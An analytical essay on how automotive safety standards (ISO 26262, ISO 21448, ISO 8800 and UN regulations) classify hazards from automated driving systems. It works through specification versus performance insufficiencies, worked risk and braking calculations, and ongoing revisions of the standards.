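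The method proposed in *Risk Management Core* starts with a formal description of how the car should behave, made up of facts and if-then rules that engineers derive partly from traffic law. Let *T* be this target behaviour and *H* the set of hazardous behaviours. In the first round, engineers assume that the car follows its rules perfectly and look for harm it would cause anyway, which is the overlap *T* ∩ *H*. In the second round, they look at hazardous departures from the rules, *H* \ *T*, such as those due to a missed detection. The car is acceptable if

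*r*(*T* ∩ *H*) + *r*(*H* \ *T*) < *r*<sub>acc</sub>,

where *r* is the risk from each set and *r*<sub>acc</sub> is the acceptable risk.

In the paper's example, an automated van approaches a crosswalk near a T-junction. Its rules treat any pedestrian near the crosswalk as intending to use it, and require the van to stop. The researchers find no harm in this scenario. They then vary it so that the pedestrian crosses between the van and the crosswalk, too far from the markings to count as near them. No rule requires the van to stop, so it continues at its target speed, even if the perception system has detected the pedestrian perfectly. The researchers classify this as a specification insufficiency because nobody considered irregular crossing when formalising the behaviour.

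The researchers assume a fleet of 1,000 vans in Berlin, each of which nearly hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk three times a year, with one death for every 3,000 near misses. That gives one death a year in about 8 million operating hours, or 1.25 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. They estimate 4.64 × 10<sup>−10</sup> deaths per hour for human drivers, based on one pedestrian death at a Berlin crosswalk in six years. The vans' risk is about 270 times as high, so the specification has to change.

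This comparison is only an illustration, because the paper describes its risk figures as rough assumptions and a single death is a weak basis for a rate. The paper also misprints the distance driven in Berlin as 8.623 million kilometres a year, which is only two or three kilometres per inhabitant. Its result requires 8.623 billion. With the printed figure, the vans would appear safer than human drivers.

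The remedy is a new requirement that the van reliably detect whether pedestrians at a crosswalk intend to cross, based on the traffic situation and not only on their position. Closing the gap in the rules creates a new demand on performance, because the prediction software will sometimes misjudge people's intentions. Engineers would examine such errors in the second round. If the new requirement were too expensive or technically impossible, they could restrict the ODD instead.

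The method does not guarantee that anyone will think of the right scenario. The researchers found the gap because they imagined a pedestrian crossing in the wrong place, and their catalogue contains only these two scenarios. They do not claim that it is complete, and they do not consider the risk from an incomplete catalogue. Still, engineers who first assume that everything works as specified are less likely to be distracted by the weaknesses of their sensors.

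### Components without a safety rating

Whether a weakness counts as an insufficiency or a fault can determine whether anyone analyses it further. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate less serious hazards QM, for "quality management", which means the standard requires no safety measures beyond ordinary quality processes. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that AI components with this rating can still be relevant to safety, contrary to common belief.

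In the motorway example, the assistant switches on by mistake on a road close to the motorway. The hazard is rated S2 for severity (severe injuries, with survival probable), E2 for exposure (low probability) and C2 for controllability (normally controllable). ISO 26262 assigns QM to this combination. If the exposure had been rated one step higher, at E3, the result would have been integrity level A.

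They then analyse the same hazard under ISO 21448, with the same severity and controllability. In their reading of the standard, engineers must assess the remaining risk whenever both values are above zero, however rare the situation is. A team could therefore stop at QM if it called the underlying learning problem a systematic fault, but would have to assess the remaining risk if it called the problem a functional insufficiency.

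The researchers assume that the remaining risk is too high, so the example does not show that a real assistant is dangerous. Based on this assumption, they add a requirement that the system use diverse sensing procedures to check that the car is within its ODD. From this they derive detailed requirements for the perception software. For example, it may make at most one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation, and if its confidence falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin to slow the car within 100 milliseconds.

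The researchers' sample target for the whole system is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, a car covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so the permitted rate of one false classification every ten hours equals 1,000 per million kilometres. All but one of these would have to be harmless or be caught by something else in the car. The researchers expect engineers to tighten the requirements if validation shows that the target is out of reach.

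### Vehicle makers and suppliers

Vehicle makers buy many of their sensors and perception programs from other companies, so the classification can affect who pays for a remedy. If a supplier promised detection at 50 metres and its product detects objects only at 40, the maker can demand a better product. If the contract specifies 40 metres and the car needs 50, the maker specified too short a range. Either case can be a performance insufficiency under ISO's definition, so the wording of the contract matters more than ISO's term in a dispute between the companies.

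A trained detector makes such disputes harder to settle. Suppose the maker orders a "pedestrian detector", the supplier collects the training data, and the detector misses wheelchair users. The maker can argue that wheelchair users are obviously pedestrians, while the supplier can reply that the maker never mentioned them in its ODD description. The companies can avoid part of this argument by agreeing in advance on who defines the classes, who checks the data and which error rates are acceptable.

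ISO 21448 has a section on sharing SOTIF work between organisations and another on elements "out of context", which suppliers develop without a particular vehicle in mind. A camera supplier, for example, has to assume where the camera will sit and what kind of glass will be in front of it. If the vehicle manufacturer mounts it lower than assumed, behind darker glass, the camera may miss people it detected in the supplier's tests, even though it still meets its data sheet. For type approval, the European Commission requires the manufacturer to document the location of each sensing component, the materials around it and critical tolerances such as the installation angle.

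This division of responsibility matters much less to the authorities. Under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer that applies for approval remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life, even after the authority has accepted the remaining risk. The manufacturer must also make suitable arrangements with suppliers about safety management. In 2026 the European Commission extended this duty to any organisation that takes part in developing, manufacturing or deploying the system, including service providers. For automated valet parking, it made the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance, even when third parties are involved.

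### How regulators draw the line

Regulators mainly distinguish hazards that involve faults from those that don't. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, has an annex of special requirements for their "functional and operational safety aspects", according to the copy on the automotive information site MarkLines. The regulation also refers explicitly to ISO/PAS 21448, the preliminary specification of 2019, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International.

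The European Commission defines the same two terms. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour. Operational safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, from disturbances such as fog or sunlight, or from foreseeable misuse and errors by people in or around the vehicle. The Commission gives false and missed detections as examples of functional insufficiencies, and says operational safety concerns hazards "without system faults". Failure to detect a pedestrian in low sun is therefore a matter of operational safety. A missing rule for wet roads presumably is too, but the definition does not mention specifications.

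The regulation retains the old ambiguity about design intent. Its definition of malfunctioning behaviour includes unintended behaviour of a component "with respect to its design intent", which could also describe a missed detection. The explicit example under operational safety makes that reading less plausible.

This division affects the approval tests. To check functional safety, the authority simulates a fault in an individual unit and observes how the system responds. It also tests the system without faults, on a track and in real traffic, and checks critical scenarios such as an object that is hard to detect. The regulation gives low sunlight that dazzles cameras as an example of a condition in such a scenario. The assessors must be competent in both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448. ISO/PAS 21448 is the 2019 specification, which did not define a class for specification insufficiencies. The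 2026 amendment left the reference to it unchanged.

Regulators can also write requirements that tolerate performance limits. UN Regulation 171, which applies to systems that assist a driver who remains in control, allows for the possibility that a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions. The system must always meet some requirements, including in all relevant tests, while its ability to meet others can depend on its limits.

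The newest rules cover systems that drive without human supervision. A UN forum approved them in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They come in two versions, UN Regulation 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, explains that countries applying Regulation 185 recognise each other's type approvals. Countries that use the technical regulation incorporate it into their own law and can let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

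Under the new rules, manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this the "center of gravity" of the draft technical regulation. The drafts also relied more on safety management and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to session reports on the regulation database GlobalAutoRegs. This approach lets authorities ask about missing requirements. Measured error rates alone do not show that a manufacturer looked for the right hazards.

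The forum adopted the rules before the details of how authorities should apply them were ready. Draft guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs covers a system's performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. Both kinds of insufficiency can appear in nominal and critical situations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows the drafters planned to submit a restructured version in September 2026. In the United States, NHTSA was working on updated voluntary guidance that October. Its potential chapters include safety cases, work zones and remote assistance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Waymo's problems with closed freeway lanes and, in one case, a school bus involved the last two topics.

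### Where the label makes no difference

Engineers do not need the classification at the start of a hazard analysis. Werling and colleagues leave out causes at this stage and consider only conditions that change the consequences of a behaviour. For example, rain can make late braking more likely, but they exclude it unless it also affects how severe the resulting collision is. This keeps the number of scenarios manageable.

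A manufacturer also doesn't need the classification to take urgent measures. When it learns of a dangerous behaviour in the field, it can switch the function off on certain stretches of road before anyone has found the cause, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways. Werling and colleagues include such temporary deactivation in their plan for field monitoring.

Engineers assessing the remaining risk must count a missed wheelchair user however they classify it. Similarly, the total excess in the earlier calculation was the same under every specification.

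## Should the two-way division be kept, changed or dropped?

Some engineers already work without the division. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), language models write descriptions of unusual road scenes, and a simulator runs them. If the automated vehicle violates a safety constraint at any moment of a run, the method records a "functional gap" and treats the scene as its triggering condition. The procedure is the same whether the gap is a missing requirement or a weak detector. Engineers also need only the umbrella term, "functional insufficiency", for the approach to test design in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025). They start from the ODD and possible triggering conditions and build scenarios around potential functional insufficiencies.

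### What a single class would lose

When engineers find a functional gap, they know that something has to change, but not what. For example, if a simulated car hits a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk, the engineers can rerun the scene and give the control program the pedestrian's true position instead of the detector's output. If the car still hits the pedestrian, its driving rules are inadequate and a better detector will not help.

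This test can show that the rules are inadequate, but not that they are complete. If a car hits someone in fog and the engineers repeat the run with perfect position data, the car will probably stop. That suggests a performance insufficiency, although a rule to drive more slowly in fog might also have prevented the collision.

Another reason to keep the specification class is that every sensor has limits, so a team can nearly always blame a hazard on them. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus. It had detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking system ignored that half in favour of the front one. A team that recorded only "limited perception" might have looked for a better sensor, but if it also had to look for specification insufficiencies, it would have had to ask how the tracker was specified to handle articulated vehicles.

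The two-way division is useful mainly because it leads engineers to examine the requirements as well as the sensors. The main objection is that analysts often can't agree whether a problem is a specification or a performance insufficiency, as the dispute over short detection ranges shows. Making them choose one could take time without making the car safer. But ISO's definitions allow an analyst to record both for the same problem, and they don't have to settle on one label for the division to be useful.

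### Errors as patterns over time

Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo and Hiroshi Kuwajima of the supplier Denso keep both classes in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, but they argue that ISO's model of cause and effect lacks the concepts to specify which errors are dangerous. A car can make up for one missed image by braking slightly harder, but after a long run of misses it may not have enough road left to brake.

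The STEAM model (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) describes errors by their size and timing. A "hazardous error pattern" is a class of error sequences that can lead to hazardous behaviour, such as missing an obstacle for more than a certain total time during one approach, whether in one stretch or several. A "hazardous behaviour pattern" describes deviations in the car's behaviour, such as interrupted braking, in the same way.

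The definition of an error depends on the component. Czarnecki and Kuwajima compare a detector's output with the true scene, but there is no true answer for prediction or planning. A prediction is wrong if, for example, it leaves out a turn that another driver might plausibly make. Czarnecki and Kuwajima judge a plan by its quality or by how far it departs from a desired policy. Engineers therefore need some specification before they can measure a planner's performance.

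### From a braking car to a limit on missed frames

The accompanying method, MoSAFE, starts from the behaviour of the car and works backwards to its components. In the main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead and should stop 5 metres behind it. At every moment, the driving policy calculates the deceleration it needs,

*a*<sub>req</sub> = *v*<sup>2</sup> / (2(*d* − 5)),

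where *v* is the car's speed and *d* its distance from the other vehicle. The car starts braking at 1 m/s² and can brake at up to 8 m/s². With correct information it brakes gently for 15 seconds and stops where it should, so the policy itself is safe in this scenario.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima then interrupt the braking. They cautiously assume that a car that sees an empty road accelerates at 1 m/s² until it is back at its original speed. They also rely on a theorem that one interruption at the worst moment is at least as dangerous as several with the same total length, so they only have to analyse single interruptions.

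Their shortest interruption that can cause a collision is 1.97 seconds, and a short calculation reproduces it. Suppose the interruption begins when the car has slowed to *v* and lasts *τ* seconds. The other vehicle is then *v*<sup>2</sup>/2 + 5 metres away. The car covers *vτ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/2 metres during the interruption and reaches a speed of *v* + *τ*, from which it needs another (*v* + *τ*)<sup>2</sup>/16 metres to stop. It just touches the other vehicle if

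*vτ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/2 + (*v* + *τ*)<sup>2</sup>/16 = *v*<sup>2</sup>/2 + 5.

The smallest *τ* that satisfies this equation is √35/3, or about 1.97 seconds, at a speed of about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h). The worst moment therefore comes late in the approach, when the car is about 8 metres from the obstacle.

Longer interruptions can cause faster collisions. The paper converts impact speeds into ISO 26262's severity classes, from S0 (the lowest) to S3.

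| Severity class | Impact speed | Shortest total interruption that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 s |
| S1 | Above 5.3 m/s | 2.29 s |
| S2 | Above 7.8 m/s | 2.76 s |
| S3 | Above 10.3 m/s | 3.57 s |

The last time in the table appears to be a misprint for 3.37 seconds. If an interruption begins at 6.93 m/s and lasts 3.37 seconds, the car reaches the obstacle at 10.3 m/s under the paper's assumptions. The other times agree with the equations.

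These times can be converted into limits for the components. At ten time steps per second, the approach lasts 150 steps, and interrupted braking cannot cause a collision if it affects fewer than 19 of them. The planner fails to brake in every step in which the tracker, the program that follows objects from frame to frame, reports no vehicle, so the same limit applies to the tracker's misses.

The tracker keeps an object on its list for several frames after the detector loses it. The tracker can therefore hide some of the detector's misses, and it never adds any, so fewer than 19 misses by the detector are also safe. For class S3 collisions, the paper gives the limit as 36 frames in one place and 35 in another, but with the corrected time it would be 34.

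A limit on the total number of misses is stricter than it needs to be for some detectors. Suppose two detectors each miss the vehicle in 30 of the 150 frames, and the tracker can bridge nine misses in a row. The first detector's misses are all isolated, so the car brakes normally. If the second detector's misses come in one run, the car loses track of the vehicle for about 21 frames, which could cause a collision if it happened at the worst moment. Engineers who apply the limit of 19 will reject both detectors, although the first poses much less risk.

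The backward analysis stops at the detector, because nobody can list every image in which its neural network will miss a vehicle. Engineers instead use test recordings to estimate how often the detector reaches the limit, separately for different kinds of vehicle, road and weather. They multiply each estimate by how often those conditions occur and add the results. If the total is too high, they can improve the detector, make the later components more tolerant of its errors or restrict the ODD.

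### A check in simulation

Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the approach on a complete automated driving system in a detailed simulator. They adjusted the model to this system, which stops within 56 frames in the test scenario. The model predicted that 7 missed frames would be harmless. Since the tracker could bridge another 9 missed frames once it had seen the vehicle, they expected up to 16 misses in a row to be safe.

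They then simulated 100 approaches for each number of consecutive misses from 23 to 27, with the misses timed to do the most damage. There were no collisions with 23 misses, but there were collisions in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The model's estimate was conservative mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the interruption than it did in the model. All 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer, and the authors expect that a search without the model would have taken far longer.

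For the safety argument, the paper proposes limiting how often the detector misses 24 or more of 56 frames. This gives up some of the model's safety margin, which a limit that also covered 17 to 23 misses would keep. By the usual statistical rule, 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

### What the refinement does to the two kinds

A derived limit makes the conformity test easier to apply, because engineers can compare the detector's performance with a number instead of a phrase like "detect vehicles". But the limit has to suit the conditions. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the same calculation gives √3 ≈ 1.73 seconds, which lowers the limit from 19 missed frames to 17. A team that kept the limit of 19 would have a specification insufficiency even though the detector had not changed.

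The refinement also makes triggering conditions less important, although both of ISO's definitions require them. A detector may miss an object because of the scenery behind it, or because of image noise that nobody can describe. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that finding the exact trigger may not be feasible, and may not be necessary if engineers know the error rate in each group of conditions. This works only if the groups separate the cases that matter, for example by distinguishing wheelchair users from other pedestrians.

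A more serious restriction is that the method needs points inside the system where engineers can set a limit. In a system made mainly of neural networks, the parts exchange long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret, so there may be no "missed vehicle" to count. According to the paper, its component analysis does not fit such systems.

For these systems, engineers can set limits on the input and on the resulting driving. *When and How Severely* (2026) does this for planners built on vision-language-action models, which process images and language and choose driving actions. A single threshold for sensor noise was needlessly strict in four of the paper's six scenarios. The paper therefore gives each scenario its own threshold and caps the share of failures in the two most serious of six severity bands. A scenario passes only if it stays within both limits. The noise thresholds become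 part of the ODD, so the specification includes a measured limit of performance.

### A wider definition of safety

Koopman and Widen think the definition of safety is too narrow for vehicles without drivers. Many of the incidents they collect injured nobody. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. A robotaxi that cannot find a safe way forward may stop in its lane and force a fire engine to wait behind it. An analyst who looks only for collisions could consider that stop a success.

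They propose that a system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its "safety constraints", which are limits that stakeholders set on risk or other aspects of the system. Losses would include damage to property and the environment and harm to society, such as delayed fire engines. Risk would cover patterns of losses as well as single events. A constraint could require a robotaxi to leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software calculates.

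A limit on total risk can miss an increase in risk to one group. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. If there were originally 100 deaths, including 15 pedestrians, there would now be 50, including 30 pedestrians. A constraint on pedestrian deaths would rule out this system despite the lower total.

None of their proposed definitions mentions functional insufficiencies, but they do not ask ISO to abolish the term. They accept that some standards may keep narrower vocabulary as long as it leaves room for the wider definitions. Engineers could therefore still use the two kinds of insufficiency to explain why a car violated a constraint. For example, a car that blocks a fire engine might lack a rule for making way, or it might fail to recognise the siren.

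A defender of the present standards could reply that broad readings of "hazard" and "specification" already cover these cases. Koopman and Widen expect companies that care mainly about compliance to choose the cheapest reading instead. They also hold that a standard's meaning should be clear from its own text, without separate guidance.

Koopman and Widen's proposal does not eliminate missing requirements, because a safety constraint is as easy to overlook as any other requirement. They concede that designers cannot know every constraint in advance, since courts may still create some, so they include feedback from the field in their definition of safety engineering.

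They also question ISO's assumption that developers can write a complete enough specification before release. Suppose there are 10,000 unknown hazards and a fleet meets each of them once in 100 million hours on average. The fleet will then meet one of them every 10,000 hours on average, and correcting that one will hardly change the rate. In that case, the manufacturer would have to manage specification insufficiencies for as long as the cars are on the road.

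### Hazards first, causes later

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), by Nolte, Salem and colleagues from the Technical University of Braunschweig and several companies, recommends postponing the classification. Engineers would first describe how the vehicle should behave, without choosing a technology. They could then identify hazards and set safety goals while "leaving open" what kind of insufficiency or fault might cause the hazards.

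In the paper's hypothetical example, an automated car drives past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop in time. The safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users would be the same if a broken sensor caused this behaviour.

The researchers use the two kinds of insufficiency only when they look for causes under ISO 21448. They find that the car cannot correctly predict how hidden pedestrians will behave, and they trace this to a specification insufficiency, because nobody specified that the operational design domain (ODD) contains hidden areas where people may be standing. The remedy starts with a new requirement that the car be able to respond to hidden road users. If the car uses trained models, the training set must therefore contain labelled examples of hidden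 areas.

Nolte and colleagues point out that this cause does not depend on how engineers build the car. A conventional planner that does not account for hidden areas would also drive too fast. Their approach therefore keeps the specification class and gives a good reason not to treat every weakness of an AI-based car as an AI problem. They go further than ISO 21448 by listing sensor-related and AI-related performance insufficiencies separately.

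The example leaves out the risk assessment, so it does not show how engineers would get from the safety goal to an acceptable error rate. The authors describe their approach as a starting point. Engineers would need detailed models that connect the ODD, the required behaviour and the training data, and nobody has yet built comprehensive ones for AI.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that causal-chain models, in which one event leads to the next, suit relatively simple systems and physical component failures but reach their limits with newer kinds of system (Leveson, 2004). ISO 21448's sequence of triggering condition, insufficiency and hazardous behaviour is also a causal chain, even though no component has to fail.

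In Leveson's alternative, STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control of behaviour that matters for safety. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains how analysts draw a system as a control structure. Controllers issue commands, actuators carry them out, and sensors observe the process under control. In the emergency brake, the control program is the controller, the brakes are the actuator, the camera and detector together are the sensor, and the car's movement towards the people ahead is the process.

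System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the technique for finding unsafe control actions that some engineers already use in SOTIF work, is based on this model. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards to prevent.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Identify scenarios in which they could occur.

For the emergency brake, one unsafe control action is that the program does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path. A cracked solder joint that cuts off the images could cause this, as could the bug that empties the pedestrian list. The detector could also miss the person in low sun, or the developers could have forgotten people who cross away from crosswalks. An STPA analyst would put all four causes on the same list. Thomas likewise lists missing design requirements alongside design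 errors, flawed assumptions and human confusion. Missing requirements are therefore still a separate kind of cause, but the same analysis looks for both faults and insufficiencies.

STAMP is most useful where the parts of a system work badly together. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that unsafe interactions can cause an accident even if no component has failed. Waymo's trouble with school buses in 2025 is an example, since it arose from the combination of an existing rule and new prediction software. With STAMP, an analyst can describe that interaction without deciding which part was insufficient.

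STPA does not supply error rates, so engineers who find that a detector might miss a pedestrian still have to measure how often it does and work out how many misses the car can tolerate. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* mentions criticism that STPA offers too little practical guidance, but still uses it to look for triggering conditions within the SOTIF process. This suggests that STPA can complement ISO 21448 without replacing its definitions. Evidence that STAMP works better overall is limited. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) supports the control-based view, but says scientific comparisons with traditional tools are only beginning.

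### Revisions under way

ISO is revising all three automotive documents concerned. According to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project record from the German standards institute, work on the second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025. DIN also reports that the revision of ISO 26262 Part 3 began on 21 October 2024 and that its draft title is now "Product development at the item level" instead of "Concept phase". ISO's functional safety working group is responsible for both projects. The project records contain no announcement of a merger of the two standards.

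| Project | Latest recorded stage | Date | Causes named in the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, second edition | Study of a working draft begun | 3 July 2026 | Insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies |
| ISO 26262 Part 1, third edition | Comment period on a working draft closed | 3 March 2026 | Malfunctioning behaviour |
| ISO 8800 Parts 1 and 2 | Registered as new projects | 7 October 2026 | "AI errors" |

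These are all early stages, and the wording can still change. Committees can also change definitions without changing the scope, so entries 3.8, 3.12 and 3.22 may change even though ISO's scope for the second edition of ISO 21448 includes the two kinds. Part 8 of ISO 26262 had reached the same stage as Part 1 on the same day.

The vocabulary has changed more visibly for AI. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800:2024 for revision on 10 February 2026. According to ISO's listings, two projects to revise it as a publicly available specification were abandoned. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* was a preliminary work item in March, but by October it was a registered project for a full international standard, alongside Part 1. Part 2 will contain general requirements for any AI technology, and ISO plans more detailed requirements for specific methods, such as machine learning, in later parts.

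The scope of the 2024 document lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but the scope of the new series mentions only "AI errors". The term could be a short name for the same three causes or the start of a different classification. The project records do not define it, but Part 1 is supposed to set the vocabulary for the whole series.
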